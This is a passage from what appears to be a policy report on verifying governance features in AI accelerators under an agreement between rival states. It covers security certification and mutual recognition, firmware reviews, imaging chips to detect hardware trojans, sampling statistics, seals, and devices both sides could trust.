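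Large cloud companies have the clearest commercial interest in common specifications, because they buy chips from several makers and have to manage them all. Alibaba could push for common security functions in China, much as Microsoft and Google did with Caliptra.

But these buyers want to know that their chips are genuine and that their customers' data is safe. They have no commercial reason to ask for workload reports to a foreign government, or for a licence that could shut down their data centres. They could use their purchasing power to make identity and attestation common across makers. Governments would have to demand the other governance features, through import rules, public procurement or a treaty.

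## Security certification and mutual recognition between rival states

A government that demands governance features in accelerators must decide whom to trust to confirm that a product has them. For ordinary security products, governments rely on certification, in which a laboratory tests the product and a national body vouches for the result. More than 30 countries, including the United States but not China, accept each other's certificates up to a fairly low level of assurance.

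### From a written requirement to a certificate

Common Criteria, also published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the main international method for certifying security products. Suppose several governments wanted to use it for the location check.

1. Experts from governments, makers and laboratories write a protection profile, which lists the security requirements for this type of product. One requirement might be that no command can switch off the location check without leaving a record.
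2. Each maker writes a security target, which describes what its own chip does to meet the profile.
3. An accredited laboratory examines the design, tests the chip and tries to break its protections.
4. A national certification body, usually a government agency, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

Every certificate must come with the security target and a report on the evaluation, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*. Buyers need to read both, because the certificate covers only the claims in the target. If a maker left the location check out of its target, the chip could get a certificate without anyone testing that check. Governments can prevent this by accepting only certificates that follow their protection profile.

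Common Criteria has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs), which set how closely the laboratory must examine a product. The current edition puts predefined packages of requirements like these in a separate part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

| Level | What the laboratory examines | Attacker it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| EAL 1 | Functions and user instructions | Basic skill |
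| EAL 2 and 3 | Also an outline of the design and the maker's own tests | Basic skill |
| EAL 4 | Also the detailed design and source code or circuit descriptions | Somewhat above basic |
| EAL 5 | Also a design in partly formal notation | Moderate skill |
| EAL 6 and 7 | Also stricter proof that the design meets the requirements, mathematical at EAL 7 | High skill |

A state with its own chip laboratory belongs in the last row. Evaluation is inexpensive compared with chip development. A leaked cable from US Embassy Beijing (2008) quotes old American government figures of $80,000 to $350,000 and 4 to 24 months. The time is a bigger problem than the expense, because chip makers release new firmware far more often than every few months.

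### FIPS 140-3 and Nvidia's H100

The United States and Canada jointly run a separate programme that validates cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that hold keys and perform encryption. Its standard, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. Level 2 requires a module to show signs of tampering if someone interferes with it. Level 3 adds stronger physical defences, such as erasing the keys when someone opens a cover, and Level 4 adds protection against unusual voltages and temperatures. US federal agencies must use validated modules to encrypt sensitive data.

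Nvidia's H100 has a Level 2 FIPS certificate, number 5446, according to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. It was issued between 28 July and 5 August 2026, judging by the dates of neighbouring certificates in atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, about four years after Nvidia introduced the chip. The certificate gives some independent support for how the H100 handles keys. But it doesn't cover location checks or workload reports, and Level 2 only requires the chip to reveal physical tampering, not withstand it.

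ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that validation takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000. One of Amazon's security chips took about 21 months. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 IUT entry*, a record in a database of certifications, shows that laboratory testing was under way by 17 September 2024. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that the government stage began in May 2025 and lasted 377 days. The chip waited 329 of those days for a reviewer, and the review took the other 48.

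This delay came mostly from a shortage of staff. Lawlor (2025), in a presentation for the testing company Lightship, reported that the programme had about 15 staff and 236 modules in the government queue. The queue grew to 281 by February 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), then shrank to 181 by 30 November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. The security controller for Vera, Nvidia's new server processor, waited only 22 days for a reviewer that summer, according to sec-certs. Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a NIST project that would speed up the process further by letting companies run automated tests and send the results directly to the government. This makes sense for catching honest mistakes, but a rival state would be unlikely to accept results from tests that the maker ran itself.

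NIST's queue includes products from three Chinese companies: Alibaba Cloud, the security-token maker Feitian, and Hikvision, a camera maker that the United States put on its Entity List in 2019. So Chinese companies will submit to an American-run process when they want the certificate. But their participation doesn't oblige China to accept the results for its own purposes.

The programme is also a model for a joint certificate. A list of new validations from NIST (2025) has a signature line for the Canadian government, so two states take responsibility for one result. If the United States and China issued certificates this way, either could block one by refusing to sign.

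### Who accepts whose certificates

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement had 33 members in December 2024, and Cyprus joined in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Some members issue certificates, while others, including Cyprus, only accept them. Germany's security agency, BSI, recognises other issuers including the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India, Malaysia and Turkey, according to its *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*.

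According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, members recognize each other's certificates only up to EAL 2 unless the product follows a collaborative protection profile, written by an international group that the Arrangement has endorsed. With such a profile, recognition can reach EAL 4. A smart card certified at EAL 5 in Germany without one would count only as EAL 2 in Japan. Accelerator makers and governments would therefore have to write a collaborative profile before a certificate for governance features could have much value abroad.

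The members also audit each other. Before a country can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members observe its certification body at work on real evaluations. They return to reassess it, normally every five years. The experts check that the body is competent, follows the method and supervises its laboratories properly.

Even so, a member may refuse a certificate when it plans to use the product to protect classified information. An older European agreement, SOG-IS's *Accord SOG IS de 1999* (1999), similarly removed the duty to recognise a certificate for a particular application if recognition would conflict with national rules.

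European countries went further than the wider Arrangement because they trusted each other more. Under the SOG-IS (2010) agreement, they recognised certificates up to EAL 4 in general, and higher ones in technical domains such as smart cards, where specialist laboratories had agreed on how to attack a product. The European Union has since replaced its members' separate schemes with one, the EUCC. According to atsec's *One year of EUCC*, the national schemes have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026. The EUCC also lets approved private companies certify products, and atsec can do so up to roughly EAL 5. This closer system depends on shared laws and supervision, which the United States and China don't have.

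### China's certification system

China uses Common Criteria, published there as the national standard GB/T 18336, but does not take part in the mutual recognition. Its standard for cryptographic modules, GM/T 0028, draws on ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard that FIPS 140-3 also adopts. American and Chinese laboratories would therefore find many of each other's test procedures familiar, though they would expect different algorithms.

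Some products need certification before they can be sold in China. The compulsory CCC mark covers many ordinary goods, including some computer equipment. China Business Review reports that government-affiliated bodies must carry out the certification in China and repeat tests that foreign laboratories have already done. Separate rules, summarised by the industry group USITO, cover critical network equipment and dedicated cybersecurity products. An agreement on accelerators could add them to an existing Chinese scheme fairly easily, but Chinese bodies would issue the certificates to meet China's own requirements.

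The terms of the Arrangement suggest why China has stayed out. As an accepting member, it would have to recognise American certificates without getting recognition for its own. To issue certificates, it would need the existing members' consent and have to let their experts observe its certification body. Either role would also conflict with China's practice of testing products at home.

That practice is well documented for the CCC mark. In its 2010 report on technical trade barriers, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) noted that China had approved 14 certification bodies and 153 testing bodies, but only six with foreign investment. China refused to accept foreign laboratories on the basis of the usual international accreditation. It first required a formal agreement between governments, which USTR called unnecessary and impracticable. That objection was reasonable for household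 appliances, but it carries less weight for AI chips, because two states negotiating over them would be writing such an agreement anyway.

### The dispute over 13 product types

In August 2007 China proposed compulsory security certification for 13 types of product, including firewalls, routers, secure databases, secure operating systems and smart-card chip operating systems. The plan would have covered ordinary commercial sales as well as government purchases. The WTO's *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Section 18 of the Protocol* (2008) records the United States' objection that other countries required such testing only for sensitive government and national security uses.

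| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2007 | China notifies the WTO of 13 draft regulations |
| March 2008 | China sets 1 May 2009 as the start date |
| September 2008 | Vice Premier Wang Qishan promises to delay the final rules while experts talk |
| November 2008 | Japan, the EU and South Korea back the American objections at the WTO |
| April 2009 | China limits the rules to government purchases and moves the start to 1 May 2010 |
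| September 2009 | China confirms that purchases by state-owned companies are exempt |

Foreign companies worried most about source code. JMC (2009), a Japanese trade association, said that Chinese certifiers might demand the code and that core technology could then leak. Coleman (2010), in *China Demands Computer Encryption Codes From Cyber Security Firms*, wrote that sellers would have to give Chinese agencies complete details of how their products worked. According to USTR, some of the Chinese standards also depended on algorithms that the regulators held and might not share.

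The leaked embassy cable gives the Chinese side of the argument as American diplomats recorded it. Liu Weijun, an official of China's certification agency, said that products above a certain assurance level would need a source code review, and that Common Criteria had the same requirement. He was broadly right, since laboratories need source code from EAL 4 upwards. But the director of the cipher regulator said four types of product, including secure routers and smart-card systems, would need a source code review whatever their assurance level. Her agency had four laboratories for this, and their tests would be in addition to the certification agency's. American companies complained that all of China's testing laboratories were affiliated with the government.

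According to the same cable, the US negotiator suggested that the two countries discuss the role of the Recognition Arrangement "in the medium term". Liu replied that China's requirements already drew in many ways on the standards behind Common Criteria. The cable records neither an American offer of membership nor a Chinese refusal. In its public submission to the WTO five months later, the United States did not mention the Arrangement, though it did ask whether China would let foreign laboratories test for the CCC mark. There is therefore little basis for saying that China turned down an invitation.

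China dropped most of what foreign companies had objected to. USTR (2009) welcomed the end of compulsory certification for commercial sales but remained "very concerned" about the rules for government purchases. A year later, USTR said American companies had to choose between making separate products for the Chinese public sector and giving up that market.

The outcome suggests that trade pressure can limit where China's certification applies, but the pressure did not get China to accept a foreign laboratory's results. China kept control over the products its own agencies buy. Those agencies' data centres are among the places American inspectors would most want to check, so the United States should expect China to insist on its own testing there. The United States would probably demand the same for its own agencies.

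### What a rival's certificate could prove

Mutual recognition depends on the foreign laboratory reporting what it finds. The Arrangement's periodic assessments are good at detecting careless work. They are much less likely to detect a laboratory that works carefully on nearly every product but has orders to overlook one hidden command in one chip, because that laboratory would behave properly whenever foreign experts were watching.

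Allies can accept the risk of a false certificate because they have little reason to deceive each other about a firewall, and a member that gets caught would damage its whole certification business. Under an agreement between rivals to limit AI development, however, a false certificate could let a state train prohibited models on thousands of chips. A government that won't rely on an ally's certificate to protect its own secrets is unlikely to rely on a rival's certificate to rule out such training.

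The recognition limits are also too low. Even with a collaborative profile, members accept results only up to EAL 4, where the evaluating laboratory simulates an attacker with slightly more than basic skill. A state laboratory could still extract the key from a chip that had passed this evaluation honestly.

Rival states could recognize each other's certificates for properties whose failure would show up in normal use. If a Chinese laboratory wrongly certified that a Huawei accelerator follows the common message format, an American verifier would get an invalid reply at the first inspection. Accepting such certificates would save the United States some routine testing, and a false one would do little lasting harm. Accepting a certificate that a chip has no hidden function would be riskier, because normal use may never expose an error.

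### Narrower arrangements

Rivals could share some of the testing without accepting each other's verdicts.

| Arrangement | What a state accepts from its rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of test reports | Measurements and records, but not the certificate | One false result may be enough to hide a flaw |
| Parallel testing | Access to the product, but no results | Each side can learn the other's secrets and keep flaws to itself |
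| Laboratories in third states | A shared choice of laboratory | Either side may pressure or hack the laboratory |
| Published reviews | A signed report from an approved reviewer | The maker may control who reviews and what comes out |

Telecoms agreements already separate testing from approval. USTR describes two, one for the Americas and one for the Asia-Pacific region, that let an importing country recognise foreign laboratories as competent to test equipment against its rules. If Mexico has put the agreement into effect, an American telephone maker can use a recognised laboratory at home to show that its product meets Mexican requirements. Under a similar agreement for accelerators, a Chinese laboratory could measure response times and check message formats against an American profile, and an American agency would decide whether to issue a certificate.

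The agency could repeat some of the tests to deter the laboratory from falsifying results. Suppose the laboratory reports 200 results and the agency repeats 20, chosen at random after it receives the report. If the laboratory has falsified 20 results, the agency has about an 89 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. If it has falsified only one, the chance is 10 per cent. Test reports are therefore useful for checks that the agency can easily repeat in full, but a poor basis for trusting a rival's search for hidden functions.

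In parallel testing, both states evaluate every product, and a chip needs a certificate from each. Suppose an honest laboratory has a 70 per cent chance of finding a particular hidden flaw. If Huawei put the flaw there for the Chinese government, the Chinese laboratory would not report it, so the United States would have only its own laboratory's 70 per cent chance of finding it. The Chinese test would still help China find accidental flaws and confirm that the chip contained nothing China had not agreed to.

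Parallel testing costs about twice as much as a single test, but makers can afford it. The states should run the two evaluations at the same time, because two 21-month processes in a row would take three and a half years. The more serious problem is the loss of secrecy. At the higher levels, American evaluators would study Huawei's source code and circuits, and Chinese evaluators would study Nvidia's. An evaluator who found an accidental flaw might report it to an intelligence agency instead of the maker. Requiring evaluators to work in a guarded room and leave all copies behind would limit theft of designs, but they could still remember a flaw. Parallel testing is easier to accept for a small, published component such as Caliptra, since both sides can already read the code.

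A laboratory in a third state would add another opinion. Malaysia, for example, already issues certificates under the Arrangement and trades heavily with both countries. Suppose its laboratory also had a 70 per cent chance of finding the flaw, but there was a 10 per cent chance that China had compromised it. It would then find and report the flaw 63 per cent of the time. Together with the American laboratory, the chance that at least one reported the flaw would be:

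1 − (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.63) = 0.89

This assumes that the two laboratories miss flaws independently, which is optimistic if they use the same methods. Few countries are likely to have laboratories that can attack the most advanced chips, and makers would have to send unreleased products and design documents abroad. American makers might need an export licence to do so. A laboratory in a third country therefore seems more useful for settling disagreements between the two national laboratories than for testing everything.

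Full certification is too slow for firmware updates, whoever does it. France and Germany recognise each other's lighter certificates, the CSPN and the BSZ, which give the laboratory a fixed amount of time for its evaluation. Under ANSSI's *BSZ CSPN mutual recognition agreement*, they aim to keep the assurance of the two schemes comparable through open discussion. The United States and China could adopt a time limit without recognising each other's certificates. Each would have, say, 30 days to review new governance firmware, and would have to give specific technical reasons for rejecting it.

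### SAFE and published firmware reviews

The Open Compute Project created a different model for the firmware in data centres. Its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE) programme began in 2023 because each large cloud company was paying for its own audit of the same devices. With SAFE, one independent firm reviews the firmware and all the customers can use the result. Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (2023) sets out three scopes, each of which includes the one before:

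- Scope 1 examines the architecture and source code, including secure boot and the handling of keys.
- Scope 2 examines the boundaries between protected and unprotected parts, including attestation and TDISP.
- Scope 3 examines resistance to physical attacks, such as disturbing the chip's power supply or measuring its emissions.

The reviewer gives the maker a confidential report with every finding and checks the maker's corrections. The reviewer then signs a short report that identifies the exact firmware by its hash and lists the remaining vulnerabilities with severity scores. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, the short report is a CoRIM file. A verifier could therefore read it automatically and reject any firmware version that lacked a report signed by an approved reviewer.

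SAFE assures customers only that somebody carried out a review by a common method, and does not give a pass or fail, according to Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*. Their team at NCC Group quickly showed that disturbing one device's main chip could plausibly defeat secure boot. Such a finding helps an inspector, who needs to know how a device fails as well as which requirements it meets. A newer set of Open Compute Project requirements, S.O.L.I.D., would let a SAFE report also confirm compliance, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

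The programme has already covered some of the components a governance specification would need. NCC Group did its published review of Caliptra under SAFE, and Microsoft named AMD as one of the first companies to prototype a SAFE report, for AMD's MI300X accelerator. Each production version of the firmware needs a review, but reviewers can focus on the changes in an update.

Two of SAFE's rules would have to change before rival states could use it. The maker chooses the reviewer from an approved list, and nobody can publish the report unless the maker asks. The maker can also keep a finding secret, typically for up to 90 days, while it works on a correction. These terms encourage companies to show their source code, but they would let Huawei or Nvidia withhold a bad result from a foreign inspector. An agreement could instead let each state nominate one reviewer for every product and require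 that both governments receive both short reports by a fixed date.

The choice of reviewers would be the most disputed issue. The Open Compute Project can suspend a firm if it doubts the firm's "allegiances", and it excludes reviewers affiliated with companies that sell vulnerabilities. A reviewer nominated by the US or Chinese government would have an obvious allegiance, and both governments have intelligence agencies that use undisclosed flaws. Each state would have to accept the other's reviewer as a representative of the rival government and limit that reviewer's access accordingly.

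## Checking that the chip matches the specification

Even a careful firmware review cannot establish that the chip itself is what its maker declared. A hidden circuit or a copied key might not show up in any SPDM reply, so inspectors have to examine both the silicon and how the chip was made.

### From open design to delivered chip

A chip begins as source code that describes its logic. Design software translates the code into a layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. Most of a layout consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each perform one logical operation. A foundry turns the layout into masks, the plates it uses to print the pattern onto silicon one layer at a time. The chips are then packaged, tested and delivered.

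| Step | What someone could change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The designer writes in a hidden function | Anyone who can read the code |
| Layout | Compromised design software adds circuits | Reviewers who can compare the layout with the code |
| Masks | Someone edits the layout file on its way to the foundry or inside it | Inspectors who compare a finished chip with the original layout |
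| Fabrication | The foundry alters the silicon's electrical properties | Almost nobody, with ordinary imaging |
| Packaging | The packager adds or substitutes a chip | Inspectors who X-ray or open the package |
| Key creation | The factory keeps a copy of the private key | Only people who watch the process |
| Delivery | Someone swaps or modifies the product | A buyer who can recognise the original |

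Open code, such as Caliptra's, directly helps only with the first row. Inspectors still have to show that the layout matches the code, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes two ways to do this. One is to repeat the maker's translation of the code into a layout, but the software may produce a different layout each time, and translating a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The other is to reconstruct the circuit from images of the chip, as companies already do in patent disputes, and compare it with the code. The paper lists this comparison as an open research problem. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the root of trust they find is connected to the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

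Careful design makes tampering harder at the later steps but doesn't prevent it. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to remove weaknesses from layouts for a 7-nanometre process, while three attackers looked for ways to insert malicious circuits. (Process sizes are labels, and smaller ones mean finer features.) Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

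Most research on altered chips assumes an honest designer and a dishonest foundry or courier. If American inspectors checked a Huawei accelerator in China, the designer, foundry, packager and owner could all be working together to deceive them. A dishonest designer could understate the chip's speed, which would give the owner computing power that the inspectors didn't know about.

### Electron microscopes and four test chips

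The most informative public experiment is in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023). One team altered the design files of four chips, which had 3.4 million cells altogether. At random places in each file, it changed four logic cells to filler, which has no logic function, and six to other types of logic cell. The chips themselves were unaltered, so each appeared to have four added logic cells and six replaced ones when compared with its file, as if a foundry had tampered with it.

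A second team removed the silicon from the back of each chip by grinding and etching, then photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. The team's software compared every cell with a model of the type named in the file. The software found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells, but also raised 21 false alarms for added cells. Replaced cells were harder to detect, and all three missed changes were on the chip with the finest features.

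*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images using software that compares the positions of vias, the small vertical metal contacts in each cell. The table gives both sets of results for replaced cells.

| Process | Area | Microscope time | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
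| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new software missed nothing, but on the 65-nanometre chip it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. For the 28-nanometre chip, it took about 23 hours on a laptop, plus two to four hours of an analyst's time. The method destroys every chip it examines, and neither study reports its cost.

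These replacements were random, and a careful attacker would choose better ones. Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do opposite things but have identical via patterns, five on the 28-nanometre chip and one each on the 90- and 40-nanometre chips. Their software usually could not tell the cells in a pair apart. In a design they did not manufacture, two swaps made a small processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. Such a processor could run firmware that its start-up checks should have rejected.

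When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine easily confused cell types from the 28-nanometre design, its area grew by only 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. A common specification could reasonably require this exclusion for the root of trust.

This check would not stop a foundry from changing the doping, the impurities that determine how each transistor behaves, because ordinary electron microscope images don't show it. Special techniques can, but they would be expensive to apply to a whole chip.

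### X-rays and infrared light

Electron microscopes show only a chip's surface, so examiners have to remove its layers to reach the transistors. X-rays pass through the layers. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* (2024) describes X-ray images with a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show the transistors in a 7-nanometre chip. Collecting the data took the researchers 40 hours. An upgrade of the institute's synchrotron, a building-sized X-ray source, could in theory cut this to one hour (Physics Today, *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, 2024). But the same researchers still consider such methods too slow for large-scale inspection (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, 2025).

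Smaller machines are slower or produce less sharp images. At NIST, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over ten hours (*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, 2026). They first thinned the chip until only six circuit layers remained, so it could not have been used again. *BeST* (November 2026) also describes X-ray imaging of one region of a thinned 40-nanometre microcontroller.

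Checking a chip with infrared light is much cheaper. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths slightly above 1,000 nanometres, and most digital cameras can detect such light with a filter removed. In *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (bunniestudios), the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang used this to look through the back of chips already mounted on circuit boards. A suitable camera costs about $180, while laboratory machines for the same purpose cost six or seven figures. The method works only if the package leaves the back of the chip exposed. Details smaller than about a micrometre blur together, so the camera shows blocks of memory but not individual logic gates.

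Infrared imaging can find hidden memory, which many hidden functions would need. Huang's Baochip-1x is a mostly open 22-nanometre chip whose package lets strong infrared light through, according to the FOSSi Foundation (2026). Without inspection, a dishonest maker could hide several kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) argues that infrared images reduce this to a few dozen bytes at most. Huang thinks the images would probably also reveal a single extra row of memory, but can't rule out that a skilled foundry insider could hide one.

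| Method | Chip examined | Finest detail | Time | Equipment | Searched for known changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | 28 to 90 nm | Parts of a logic cell | 12 to 50 hours per mm² | Microscope and etching laboratory | Yes |
| X-rays from a synchrotron | 7 nm | 4 nm | 40 hours for a small sample | A building-sized source | No |
| X-rays in a laboratory | 130 nm | 75 to 80 nm | About 10 hours for 1,200 µm³ | Modified electron microscope | No |
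| Infrared light | 22 and 55 nm | About 1 µm | Seconds per exposure | $180 to about $1 million | No |

Only the electron microscope studies report detection and false alarm rates. The others show what a method can reveal, which is weaker evidence that an inspector would notice a change.

### How far the results reach to accelerators

Current accelerators use processes of about 7 nanometres or finer, and their chips are hundreds of times larger than the ones in the microscope test. Take a chip of 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of Nvidia's H100. At the pace of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need:

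800 / 0.96 × 36 hours ≈ 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years

At the same false alarm rate per square millimetre, people would have to check about 76,000 places. Both figures are optimistic, because finer features require more detailed images and Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells will become more common as processes shrink. NIST's X-ray machine, which scanned about 250 square micrometres in ten hours, would take more than 3,000 years to cover the chip, and its images would be far too coarse to show the transistors.

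More microscopes would shorten the wait, and a hundred could finish in under two weeks at the 28-nanometre pace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests grinding identical chips to different depths, so that laboratories can photograph all the layers at once.

Inspectors could instead examine only the root of trust. A block the size of Caliptra, about a quarter of a square millimetre, would take one microscope a little over nine hours at that pace. This is practical, but it would miss a circuit elsewhere on the accelerator that sends the root of trust false measurements.

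Once technicians had removed the cooling equipment, infrared imaging could show whether an accelerator's large blocks match a reference image, but it would probably miss a small hidden circuit. Advanced chips have more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre, so a thousand simple logic gates would fit in a square about six micrometres wide. That square would be four or five pixels wide in Huang's images.

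Inspectors can't yet verify a whole modern accelerator at reasonable cost, but they could check a much simpler chip or a small part of an accelerator.

### How many chips to test

Since the most thorough test destroys the chip, inspectors can apply it only to a sample. If a share *p* of the chips is altered and inspectors test *n* at random, each pick has a probability of 1 − *p* of being a genuine chip. The probability of finding at least one altered chip is therefore:

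*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table shows how many tests it takes to reach 95 per cent. The last column assumes that inspectors image only a root of trust the size of Caliptra, at the 28-nanometre pace.

| Share altered | Altered chips among 100,000 | Chips to test | Time on one microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 59 | 23 days |
| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 4 months |
| 0.1% | 100 | 2,995 | 3.2 years |

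If each accelerator cost $30,000, destroying 299 would cost about $9 million, which two large states could afford. Whether 1 per cent is strict enough depends on how many altered chips a cheat needs. One per cent of a million chips is 10,000, which is enough for a substantial training run.

The formula assumes that the sample is random. An owner who chooses the chips, or learns in advance which ones the inspectors will take, can hand over genuine ones every time, so even 10,000 tests would prove nothing. Inspectors should draw from the full register of chips after installation and remove the chips they select immediately. They should also sample each data centre separately. A maker might send 1,000 altered chips to one site with 10,000 accelerators. Those chips could be only 0.1 per cent of the country's total but 10 per cent of that site's, and 29 tests there would be enough.

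The calculation also assumes a reliable test. If the test detects an altered chip only half the time, the effective share is *p*/2, and 598 tests are needed instead of 299. If the alteration consists of look-alike cells that the test can't distinguish from the originals, no sample is large enough. False alarms matter too, because a state that accuses its rival after mistaking a dust particle for an alteration will soon lose credibility.

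The number of chips that must be examined also depends on where the change was made. A change to a mask appears in every chip the foundry prints with that mask, so examining one chip well may expose it. A courier who swaps packages may affect very few chips, so finding one may require a larger sample. Copying a key doesn't change the chip, so examining the chip can't reveal it. The best protection against copying is for each side to contribute a secret random number when the chip creates its key, so that any copy the factory kept would be incomplete.

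### Keys recovered through physical access

An attacker can still extract a genuine chip's key after the chip reaches the owner's building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the confidential-computing functions of recent Intel and AMD server processors. With physical access to the hardware, they recovered keys used for attestation. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers said the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia's confidential mode relies on a virtual machine that these processors protect.

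Intel and AMD did not treat this as a fault they had to correct. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD does sometimes go beyond this policy. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes firmware updates released in December 2025 as an extra precaution against a different attack that requires physical access.

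The makers' position is defensible for ordinary cloud customers, since a reputable cloud company guards its buildings and has little to gain from attacking its own servers. Under an arms-control agreement, however, the owner is the party being checked. The makers' promises don't cover attacks by such an owner, which can keep the hardware for years, control who enters the room and call on a state laboratory.

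Inspectors should therefore not treat a valid attestation from an unguarded data centre as independent evidence. A monitoring program that runs in a protected virtual machine is especially exposed because its reports depend on the processor's keys. Sending challenges directly to the accelerator reduces this dependence, but the accelerator's key also needs physical protection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

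### Seals and enclosures

If inspectors cannot make the hardware resist an attack, they can try to ensure that an attack leaves a trace. A seal makes it hard to open a server and close it again unnoticed, though it does not keep anyone out. One kind of seal contains a random pattern, such as glitter set in clear resin. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they apply the seal and check it against the photograph on later visits.

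Repairs complicate the use of seals. If technicians must open 5 per cent of 100,000 sealed servers each year, they will break about 14 seals a day for innocent reasons. An agreement would need a procedure for these cases, such as filming each repair, or retiring the chip's old key and registering a new one in front of inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists cameras and chip counts among the measures available immediately, as long as inspectors can enter the building.

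Seals also reveal a break-in only at the next inspection. By then, someone could have used a stolen key to sign months of false reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes an enclosure that would erase the keys as soon as it detected a break-in. Its sensors would be separate from the processor that enforces the rules, so that nobody could trigger the erasure remotely. This matters to an owner who fears that a rival could disable a data centre with one command. All parties would need to monitor the factories that make the enclosures.

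Inspectors need to test a sample of the chips first and then protect the rest, because neither a seal nor an enclosure shows what was inside when it was closed.

### Devices that both sides could trust

The two states could also move the most sensitive work to a device simple enough for both to examine. This device would hold the key and sign the reports, while the accelerator remained largely closed to inspection.

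| Approach | Why both sides might trust it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate security chip on an older process | It has few functions, and microscopes can show its features | Someone could interfere with its connection to the accelerator |
| Joint manufacture | Engineers from both states watch every step | It needs a factory that admits both, and watchers can miss a subtle change |
| Each side supplies its own chip | Neither side depends on the other's supplier | The host may suspect the foreign chip of spying |
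| Random choice among identical units | Neither side knows which unit will go into use | It needs spare units and a reliable test |

A separate chip on an older process is probably the most practical starting point. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* presents Huang's chip as suitable for high-assurance applications, so such designs already exist. A 90-nanometre process would be even easier to inspect, since the microscope needed only 34 hours for two square millimetres of the test chip. Such chips are also cheap enough that hundreds could be destroyed. A signature or a location check needs little computing power, so the older process would not limit the chip much.

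Joint manufacture would let both states check the masks, follow the wafers through the factory and watch the keys being created. It would be much easier to arrange for a small run of security chips than for accelerators, which are made in the most advanced factories. Those factories have trade secrets to protect, and few would admit engineers from a rival state.

If each side supplies its own chip, the inspecting state can buy from companies it trusts. But the host would want to examine the inspecting state's chip before letting it near the host's models, and the inspecting state would want to make sure the examination hadn't altered the chip.

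None of these devices can confirm that the information an accelerator reports is accurate. A trusted chip can time a location check or sign the reading of an off-chip power sensor. But if it signs the accelerator's own count of operations, the signature proves only that the accelerator reported that number.

Arms-control researchers have proposed randomly choosing the equipment used to inspect nuclear warheads, because the host worries that it will leak secrets and the inspectors worry that it will give false results. One side supplies several identical units, and the two sides then choose one at random to use and at least one to take apart. If there are 20 units and the inspectors take apart the 19 that are not in use, a supplier who has altered one unit has a 5 per cent chance of success. Altering more units doesn't help, because at least one of them would be among the 19. With only two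 units, the chance rises to 50 per cent. Neither side may control the draw, and both must guard the chosen unit afterwards. The method would work well for a cheap security chip, provided the examination can reveal the alteration, but would be far more expensive and less reliable for a whole accelerator.
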